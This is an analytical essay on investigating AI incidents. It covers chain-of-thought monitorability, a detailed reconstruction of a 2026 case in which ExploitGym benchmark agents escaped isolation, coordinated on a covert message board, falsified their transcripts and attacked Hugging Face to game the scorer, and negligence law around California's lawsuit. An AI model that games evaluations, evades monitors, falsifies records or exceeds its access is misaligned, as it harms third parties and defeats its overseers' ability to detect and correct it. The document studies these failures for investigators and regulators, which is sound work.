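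The monitor's hit rate is a bigger concern because it may differ between the two models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reports that Astra's monitorability has decreased and that its chain of thought is less likely to include incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehavior but only 40% of Astra's, with no false alarms, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and most of the improvement would disappear.

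Those hit rates are invented, and the real difference may be much smaller for serious misbehavior. Deleting someone's files leaves a trace in the model's actions, and OpenAI found that monitors often don't need the reasoning text to catch highly destructive acts. OpenAI also says its concern comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. But it found that Astra was harder to monitor in ordinary tests too, mainly because Astra writes shorter reasoning that leaves out evidence. An auditor comparing two models should ask for the monitor's hit rate on each before comparing the number of flags.

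METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior partly reassured METR because it was obvious and OpenAI caught and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later, OpenAI released a model with fewer flags and lower monitorability. Either better alignment or weaker detection would explain the drop in flags, so the count alone is weak evidence for either.

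### Chain of thought as evidence of why a model acted

A chain of thought can be the best available evidence of why a model did something. If a log shows that a model opened a file of passwords, the reasoning text may show that it was looking for a way around a restriction. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than monitors with access only to the model's actions. The reasoning text is therefore valuable after an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in, when investigators want to know whether an action was a mistake or planned.

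The reasoning text still does not directly show what caused the action. In some of OpenAI's health tests, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a different, plausible justification. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the text's faithfulness also depends on where the influence appears, such as in a user's message or a tool's output. OpenAI also found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning far better than earlier models.

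An explicit plan in a model's written reasoning deserves more weight than an innocent explanation. If a model writes that it will disable a check and then disables it, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If it gives a harmless reason, that reason may be true, or the model may have left out what really influenced it. Missing reasoning proves even less, since Astra sometimes writes almost none. Even an explicit plan can mislead if someone reads it on its own. OpenAI's monitors sometimes wrongly flagged GPT-5.6 Sol because it had mentioned shortcuts that it later undid.

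Investigators should also ask for the original reasoning text, because evidence can be lost when it is summarized. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared raw reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 with summaries and found clear signs of evaluation awareness in 5.1% of the raw texts but only 2.6% of the summaries. In the UK institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks, so someone relying on them could have had no explanation for much of what the model did.

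Staff may never have read what the model wrote, so the text is not evidence of what the company knew. Suppose a model writes on June 1 that it will hide a file from its monitor. If no alert goes off and nobody opens the record until June 20, the text alone cannot show that the company discovered anything on June 1. It might help show what a careful company would have found by looking, which matters under a duty of reasonable care.

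The alert system and staff provide better evidence of what the developer knew. OpenAI's monitoring pages its security team about the most urgent problems and flags others less urgently. A record that an engineer received a page at 3:10 and acknowledged it at 3:14 is strong evidence that someone at the company knew about the alert by 3:14. It doesn't show what she understood, but her messages over the next hour may. A low-priority flag in an unread queue is much weaker evidence that anyone knew.

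Even proof that staff read the text may not show that they had to report it. Kodama and Chen note that under SB 53, deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count as a critical safety incident. An investigator therefore has to establish whether the model was in such a test or doing real work before counting the 15-day reporting deadline from the date of an alert.

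## Reconstructing an incident from its records

Incident investigators preserve the records, establish who has held them, build a timeline, work out who or what took each action, test rival explanations of the cause, and find out what people knew and when. Records can often prove directly what happened and when. Investigators usually have to infer the cause and what people understood, so their findings on these questions can be much weaker, even when their account of the events and their timing is very reliable.

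The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a good case for applying these steps because three detailed accounts of it are public.

### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model tries to exploit a particular software flaw. The company started tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that run commands and work through a task on their own. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

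*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

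These dates come from OpenAI's report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training posts the first known message for other agents |
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the internal service that supplies their software packages |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
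| July 4–6 | The package service fails; responders find the break-in and replace the service |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents start a new message board and reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI receives another alert, then links its agents to the intrusion |
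| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' involvement |

### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face published its forensic report on July 27, with four named authors and more than 130 other signatories, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The company had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI published its report on August 26, the same day as the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization.

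| Account | What its authors could see | Who set the scope | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own systems; the agents' logs from an outside code sandbox that they used | Hugging Face | Agents running on OpenAI models carried out the intrusion, apparently to steal test solutions |
| OpenAI | Its own infrastructure, agent records and staff | OpenAI | Agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark; unsolved tasks, persistence and messages between agents contributed |
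| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on seven questions | About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked |

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried out the METR and Redwood investigation. They spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but the work focused on July 7–13, and almost all the records they reviewed came from those days. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except a general description of the scope and terms.

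The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

The three accounts are not independent. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI also used the METR team's findings in its own analysis, and the METR team relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack. Agreement among the accounts therefore corroborates a point only where they drew on separate records.

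### Preserving records and establishing custody

Engineers who contain an attack often destroy evidence of it, because the quickest way to make a machine safe is to wipe it. An investigator tries to copy the records first. The investigator should also record a hash of each copy, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later changes the file, even by one character, its hash will no longer match the recorded one.

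The chain of custody is the documented history of who held a record and what they did to it. A signed custody log is direct evidence of who signed for a copy, but that the copy is still genuine has to be inferred. A matching hash makes that inference very safe. It cannot detect changes made before the investigator took the copy, though, and the risk of such changes was unusually high here.

OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By its own account, agents had gained administrator access on July 13 to the service that held the board, and had broken deeper into the surrounding systems on July 19. The agents may therefore have been able to edit the messages for a week before the copy. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the board, because the transcripts contained failed attempts to edit or delete messages but no successful ones. They could not rule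 it out, and they had no transcripts of the July 19 break-in.

The earlier records are also incomplete. The replacement package service that OpenAI brought online on July 6 contained none of the old messages. The METR team saw no board activity from before the switch and only one earlier transcript, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that the team was not missing any critical steps. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage, so a later investigator could ask for it and check.

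### Falsified and missing records

A transcript is normally direct evidence of the commands an agent ran. In this incident, some agents falsified their own transcripts, so the recorded command or output was not the real one. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, or about 7%.

Most of the 1,300 transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so 7% is not the rate among the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started. Every falsification the team found was a small, obvious test, so the figure also does not mean that 7% of the recorded commands are false. The true number of altered transcripts is probably higher than 96, since the team knew of several cases that its search had missed.

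This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a separate log that the agents never reached. But the METR team guessed that any grader checking the agents' conduct would have used transcripts like the ones the team had. Someone with access could settle the matter by comparing one of the 96 altered transcripts with the log that OpenAI's monitors used for the same agent.

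The falsified entries barely weaken the evidence that agents attacked Hugging Face, because altering a transcript does not change the records on Hugging Face's servers. They matter more for questions that investigators can answer only from the transcripts, such as what a particular agent tried inside OpenAI's network. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the benchmark's automated scorer rather than human investigators. This is mildly reassuring, but a false entry misleads investigators just as well.

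Investigators also need to know how much of the record is missing. The METR team picked 100 random messages from the board and searched its transcripts for the agents that wrote them. It identified a likely author for 99 messages and the exact action for 93. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. With one miss in 100, the lower bound at 95% confidence is only about 95%, so "well over" slightly overstates the result.

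An earlier version of this test, on the investigators' second visit, had exposed a much bigger problem. They had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They traced a sample of messages and found that these transcripts contained only a minority of the attack-related activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some duplicates, selected by a simple search that the investigators could understand and check.

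The investigators didn't learn until that third visit that agents had successfully falsified transcripts. If they had published after the second visit, their report would have omitted one of its most important findings.

### Building the timeline

A timestamp is direct evidence of when a machine recorded an event, if its clock was right. Many of the times in the METR and Redwood report are inferences, because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The team looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, such as in a website's response, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

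To test the method, the team hid known times and estimated them from the known times around them. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The test favored stretches where known times were close together, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The method is good enough to show which day the attack spread, but settling which of two agents acted first might require a better record.

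The reports agree closely on some times. OpenAI puts the first command an agent ran on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on July 11, and Wijk and colleagues at METR put it at around 16:00. They differ on when the main message board began. OpenAI's table of events lists the first confirmed write to a board at 16:01 on July 8, while Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00.

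The difference may come from how each account defined a message. The agent that founded the main board had made test entries about seven hours before it first wrote something for other agents to read, and OpenAI may have counted one of those entries as a message. A log can prove that an agent wrote an entry at 16:01, but someone has to infer whether the agent meant it as communication. When two timelines disagree, it is worth checking whether they refer to the same event before assuming that one is wrong.

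### Attributing the attack

An access log can directly prove that somebody used a particular login, but investigators usually have to infer who it was. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of its evidence, which covered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13 that the company could recover. Those records could show what the attacker did, but connecting the attacker to OpenAI's evaluation took evidence from both companies.

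On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

The matching credentials alone would leave some doubt, because some Hugging Face credentials had been exposed on the internet and a different attacker might have found the same ones. It is much harder to explain why a different attacker would also have used that storage account and left behind the address of an internal OpenAI service.

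The matches between the two companies' records are the best corroboration in the case, because the companies collected those records separately, before they began sharing information. The conclusion that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face requires only that the records are accurate and that the matches mean both companies were looking at the same attacker. Both points are well supported, and OpenAI also admits the finding, so the conclusion is close to certain.

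The figure of about 700 agents is less certain because Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts and label the agents that took part, and the error rate of that labeling is unknown.

It can also be hard to tell which agent wrote a message. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and at least one agent impersonated another by accident, so a name on a message was only circumstantial evidence of who wrote it. The METR team became more confident in the names on its third visit, when it had enough transcripts to trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it.

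### Testing explanations of the cause

Hugging Face wrote that it believed the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, and made clear that this was an inference. OpenAI likewise described an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Hugging Face's records do little to show whether the agents wanted solutions or information about the scorer. Agents with either motive would search private datasets connected with the benchmark, so evidence of those searches has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two motives.

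The METR team could read the agents' chains of thought, which distinguish the motives better. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They wrote that the scorer would probably reject answers reached improperly, so they still lacked knowledge of what it checked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up any check on how answers were reached.

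The team also had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. Most agents had both motives, so these totals don't show which motive was stronger. When the model chose a main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of other agents' attempts for roughly 30%.

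The METR team's explanation is the better supported of the two, but its chain has four links:

- The transcripts are complete and genuine on this point.
- The reasoning text reflects what actually drove the agents.
- The AI model labeled the motives correctly, which the investigators did not have time to check carefully.
- The 100 agents are typical of the 700.

None of these is especially doubtful, but together they make the motive much less certain than the attack itself.

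An investigator also has to ask why the agents were looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This is strong evidence that agents turned to the board partly because their tasks were hopeless.

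OpenAI's models never solved 22% of ExploitGym's tasks, but that figure does not show how many of the tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators put the share at about 30% to 40%. One possible explanation for the difference is that models cheated on some of the tasks that OpenAI counted as solved.

OpenAI names other causes. It found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model, partly because the training sometimes rewarded them. After the incident, it reran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and software it uses in its products, and found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Repeating an event with one condition changed is a good way to test a cause, but OpenAI called these experiments preliminary. Training and safeguards were outside the METR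 team's scope, so the evidence for these causes comes only from OpenAI.

### Using AI models as analysts

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, and three people could not read them all in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Hugging Face said that it, too, had analyzed the intrusion largely with AI.

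The METR team reports that its analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One wrote up a malicious change to a Hugging Face code repository without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they said they could not rule it out.

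The investigators spot-checked the work where they could. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for agents that had considered warning a human about the attack, and it returned 10 examples. Only 3 to 6 were real, and none of those agents warned anyone. Checking 10 examples by hand is easy, but finding examples the model missed would mean reading the transcripts.

The team's positive findings are better evidence than its negative ones. A person can read a passage GPT-5.6 Sol found in which an agent plans to alter a record, but has to trust the model's search when it turns up very little sign that agents tried to hide from humans. A model that took part in the attack might be worst at finding deception where it occurred. Schum and Martin's warning about sources applies here, because the model's error rate may depend on the fact in dispute.

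Future investigators could reduce this problem by repeating the important searches with another company's model. They could also measure the analyst's hit rate by planting invented examples of concealment in the transcripts. They cannot realistically avoid AI altogether for an incident of this size. Wijk and colleagues said a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

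### Who knew what, and when

The only public account of what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack is OpenAI's own. It describes three warnings.

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, along with instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom it told. On June 27, responders followed an alert to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the service failed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it.

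The finding that some staff knew about a message board by June 27 is fairly strong. The responders recorded what they saw or recalled it later, and OpenAI then summarized it. Each step could introduce an error, but OpenAI's summary is an admission. OpenAI also admits the late-May observation, but more vaguely, giving only an approximate date and no detail about how the team interpreted it.

OpenAI then says that the board's existence, and the significance of the messages, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time of the July repairs. This is much weaker evidence, because it helps OpenAI and is a claim about what several unnamed people did not know. Verifying it would take interviews and a search of their messages. The statement also leaves out other leaders, such as those in charge of research. It could still be true if the responders who understood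 the June alert never passed on what they had found.

The original records would be much better evidence than the summary. An investigator would want the June 27 alert, the responders' notes, and the message in which on-call staff advised against stopping the run. The decision to resume evaluations on July 7 may be the most useful one to examine, including who approved it and what they had read beforehand.

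One unexplained event might also be evidence of what staff knew. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues thought something outside the agents had probably ended the runs, but they did not know what. OpenAI's table of key events does not list the stoppage. An automatic process or a technical failure could have caused it. If a person stopped the runs, an investigator would need to know why, because OpenAI dates its discovery of the suspicious activity to a week later.

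No outside investigator has publicly examined these questions. Hugging Face could not see what happened inside OpenAI, and the METR team asked about the agents. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate "key findings", but does not say which ones. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner, but that does not settle whether its response broke any duty.

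### How independent the METR investigation was

The investigation's terms give good reason to doubt that it was really independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied all the records, and could remove non-public information from the report. It also commented on drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. OpenAI limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private draft had more than 100. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not question the research model that had led the attack.

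The investigators answer part of this objection. METR took no payment apart from the computing credit. OpenAI agreed from the start to let the investigators publish the general terms, so readers can judge the limits. The report also states at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. No contract term would remove this pressure. The investigators say it affected their judgment calls about drafting, editing and redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

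OpenAI's report calls the investigation independent and does not discuss the objection. OpenAI replied only about particular limits, telling the investigators that it redacted material to protect intellectual property, that assembling all the records they first requested would take substantial extra time, and that it had locked its own researchers out of the research model too.

OpenAI's conduct is some evidence in its favor. It invited the team back twice, and the extra records led to a finding that a company trying to control the story would have preferred to avoid. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains almost nothing about what the company did. The team's independence on the agreed questions can't make up for leaving the others out.

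METR had earlier published an outline of what an independent investigation should cover after an AI model acts against its developer's intentions. Six of the seven questions resemble ones in that outline. The agreement with OpenAI left out three of the outline's other topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. These topics matter most for predicting another incident. METR still regards the exercise as a strong precedent and thinks companies should bring in independent researchers early.

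### Comparison with air-accident investigation

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates air accidents to find their probable cause and recommend ways to prevent others. Under its regulations, its investigations do not determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. If an airline or a pilot has broken the rules, a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, can take action against them.

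METR and Redwood similarly tried to explain the agents' behavior and did not judge whether OpenAI had met its obligations. But their access was very different from that of NTSB investigators, who can inspect the wreckage, take the flight recorders, and compel people to produce records or testify. The NTSB also decides what to investigate and what to publish.

Airlines and aircraft manufacturers usually help the NTSB because they know the equipment best. They work under the agency's direction, cannot send lawyers to represent them in the investigation, and do not write the conclusions. So the METR team's reliance on OpenAI's researchers was not unusual in itself. But unlike a company helping the NTSB, OpenAI had the final say over which records the investigators saw and what they could publish.

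Legal powers would also remove the pressure that METR described. An AI developer that has invited investigators in once can decline to do so again if it disliked their report, whereas an airline cannot keep the NTSB from investigating its next crash.

Engineers may speak more freely about their mistakes to an investigator who is not trying to punish anyone. But an investigation that assigns no blame may also leave a regulator without the facts needed to enforce a duty. An NTSB-style report on this incident might explain in detail why the agents attacked Hugging Face without deciding whether the on-call staff should have stopped the run on June 27. The regulator would have to investigate that question separately, and witnesses would then have more reason to be careful about what they said.

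## Inferring a breach from an incident or from missing records

After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general argued that the incident itself showed OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Outsiders often infer a breach from the harm in this way because they can see the harm but not the company's conduct. But careful companies have accidents too, so an incident is evidence of a breach only if it is more likely to happen to a developer that broke its duty than to one that kept it.

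### How much an incident proves

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the invented developer left out a required safeguard during a test. One of its models then escapes onto the internet. If 20% of developers that omit the safeguard have an escape like this, compared with 2% of those that use it, the likelihood ratio is 10:

10 × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.11

Odds of 1.11 correspond to a probability of about 53%. If instead 10% of developers that use the safeguard have an escape, the ratio falls to 2, and the same incident raises the regulator's estimate only to about 18%.

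The answer therefore depends on how often compliant developers have escapes, and nobody has good figures. Few companies run such tests, and they can't report an escape they never noticed. The regulator can make some progress by finding out how the model got out. If it used a gap that the safeguard would have closed, such escapes should be much rarer among developers that had the safeguard. If it used a flaw that the safeguard doesn't address, such escapes are about as common among developers with the safeguard as among those without it, so the escape is barely evidence of a breach.

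The regulator also has to specify which duty it thinks the company breached, because an incident is evidence of a breach only if that breach would make the incident more likely. For example, a company that publishes its transparency report late is no more likely to lose control of a model, so losing control of a model is no evidence that the report was late.

A clean record is weak evidence of compliance. With the original figures, a developer avoids an escape 80% of the time without the safeguard and 98% of the time with it. Learning that there was no escape therefore lowers the regulator's estimated probability of a breach only from 10% to about 8%.

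### Res ipsa loquitur

Courts sometimes accept an accident by itself as evidence of carelessness. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and injured a man in the street. He could not show what anyone inside had done wrong, but the court allowed his claim because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

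California's courts set three conditions for applying res ipsa loquitur, the doctrine that allows a court to infer negligence from an accident. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily does not happen without negligence, something under the defendant's exclusive control must have caused it, and the injured person must not have contributed to it. If all three hold, section 646 of the state's Evidence Code requires the defendant to produce evidence that it was not negligent, or that its negligence did not cause the accident. In 1993, the state's Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine in the case of a man who slipped on a slice of lunch meat at a school. Someone might have dropped the meat a minute earlier, so the same accident could easily have happened at a careful school.

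The word "ordinarily" can mislead. Suppose careful companies have a certain accident once in 1,000 tests and careless companies have it twice in 1,000. The accident ordinarily does not happen without negligence, yet its likelihood ratio is only 2. Kaye made a similar objection in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur* (1979), arguing that courts should ask how probable negligence is once the accident has happened.

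The Hugging Face attack fits the doctrine only partly. OpenAI controlled the test environment. But its agents also used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Nobody knows what ordinarily causes an attack by hundreds of AI agents. In an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face's chief executive said he thought this was the first time something so autonomous had carried out such an attack.

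A narrower description of the event helps the state more. Engineers have decades of experience isolating computers from the internet, so an expert could say how often a properly isolated machine gets online. That would support an inference about whether the machine was properly isolated, but not about how OpenAI trained or monitored its agents.

### Earlier warnings and industry custom

Earlier warnings can show that a danger was foreseeable, and specific ones are usually better evidence. California points out in its lawsuit that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly ten years. This shows that the company knew about the general danger, but a careful company would have known too. The alert of June 27 is more useful because it revealed a specific route into the network, and on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. An expert can say whether a careful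 company would have stopped the run that day.

A defendant can be at fault even if it did what everyone else in its industry does. Custom is relevant, because a precaution that nobody takes may be impractical or too expensive, but it does not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their coal barges in a storm off the coast of New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners of these two responsible, because sets were cheap and available and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting them.

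AI developers may have a similar custom. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many leading companies mostly rely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. OpenAI could use this to argue that its monitoring was normal. The state could reply that the whole industry was careless, but it would need evidence that better safeguards were available at a reasonable price. The best evidence would be that another developer ran similar tests on machines with no route to the internet.

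Industry custom matters much less if a developer has made a specific promise. A company that promises more in its framework than its rivals do still has to keep that promise.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

People who know that something happened tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. In an experiment, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave students a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won estimated that the chance beforehand had been 57%.

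Hindsight can also change judgments of liability. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people to judge a city's decision about paying for a precaution against winter flooding. Of those deciding in advance, 24% thought the city should pay. Of those told that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. A warning about hindsight bias made almost no difference.

Outcome bias is a related mistake, in which people judge a decision by its result even when they know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988) had students rate a surgeon's decision to perform a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. The students rated the decision as worse if the patient died, although the surgeon had the same information in both cases.

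Hindsight bias may affect judges too. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges and found that learning the result of an appeal made them more likely to say they would have predicted it. This matters for the OpenAI lawsuit because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that judges, not juries, decide government claims for penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

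People can change their minds after an accident without being biased. A flood is evidence that the risk of flooding was higher than people thought, but it is a mistake to assume that the city could have known this before the flood.

An investigator can reduce hindsight bias by hiding the outcome from reviewers. To judge how staff responded to the June 27 alert, the investigator could mix that alert with 50 others from ordinary weeks and ask outside security engineers who don't know what followed which ones justified stopping a run. If most of the engineers pick the June 27 alert, that is good evidence that OpenAI's staff should have acted on it. If they also pick 20 others, the investigator should find out what staff normally did about alerts like these.

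### California's complaint against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The filing is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The state makes the allegations in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* "based on information and belief", which means it believes them but does not claim to know them firsthand. A complaint lists what the state intends to prove, so it is not itself evidence of those claims.

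| Allegation | Evidence the state cites | Links still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was foreseeable | OpenAI's own warnings about AI cyberattacks; signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped | Who saw the signs and what they understood; whether a careful company would have stopped the tests |
| OpenAI misled the public about safety | Its assurances of strict control, constant oversight and secure test environments; the later escapes | The exact words and dates; the state of the safeguards on those dates |
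| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times | What OpenAI told the attorney general's office | What counted as losing control; the dates; the number of tests; the harm each time |
| OpenAI did not have the monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for | The delay of several days before OpenAI discovered the attack | The clause that required such monitoring for these tests; what monitoring was running in July |

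The last allegation comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a news summary written with AI assistance, so it is worth checking against the complaint. In the complaint's introduction, the California Attorney General's Office does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, and IBTimes UK describes the same two claims. SB 53 could still play a role. It requires a large developer to follow its framework, and the alleged conduct sounds like a violation. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. If the state relied on SB 53, it would have to prove the same elements as in a lawsuit under that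 Act, including that the Preparedness Framework was the document the Act bound OpenAI to follow.

The state may have chosen the older laws for practical reasons. Those laws let a judge order OpenAI to change its practices, while SB 53 provides only for penalties. SB 53 also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law the state can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it.

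The drawback is a smaller penalty for each violation, $2,500 per defendant instead of up to $1 million. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted every misleading statement, or every person a statement reached.

#### Signs that OpenAI "ignored or missed"

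The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escapes before the attack. To prove that staff ignored a sign, the state has to show that they saw and understood it, but to prove that they carelessly missed one, it has to show that a careful company would have been looking. OpenAI has admitted that some staff knew about a message board by June 27, so the state's strongest evidence on this point may come from OpenAI's own report.

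The state says that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. If OpenAI knew about this before the July attack, it would be strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable. However, the state lists attacks on foreign government databases among those that OpenAI and others have identified since July, so OpenAI may not have known in time. If it found out only afterwards, the June incident suggests that its monitoring was poor but does not show that anyone ignored a warning.

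The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its responders found Hugging Face credentials on July 20 and contacted the company. Emails from that day should show who told whom. In either version, OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had broken into another company.

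#### What the figure of 80 means

OpenAI itself admitted how many times it lost control of agents, which is good evidence that the number is about right. But the number's meaning has changed as people have repeated it. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times during testing. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, then called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the attack as one of at least 80 reported cyber incidents, which makes the others sound like cyberattacks. IBTimes UK is more careful, noting that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

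The count is also weak evidence of how careful OpenAI was unless we know how many tests it ran and how well it looked for problems. Suppose one company loses control 200 times and notices 40% of them, while another loses control 100 times and notices 80%. Both would report 80 cases, although the first lost control twice as often.

The 80 cases may not be independent either. If 50 of them came from one fault in one test environment, they are mostly evidence of that fault. It would help to know how many came after OpenAI first learned of the fault, because repeated escapes through a known fault are much better evidence of carelessness than the total number of cases.

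### OpenAI's answers

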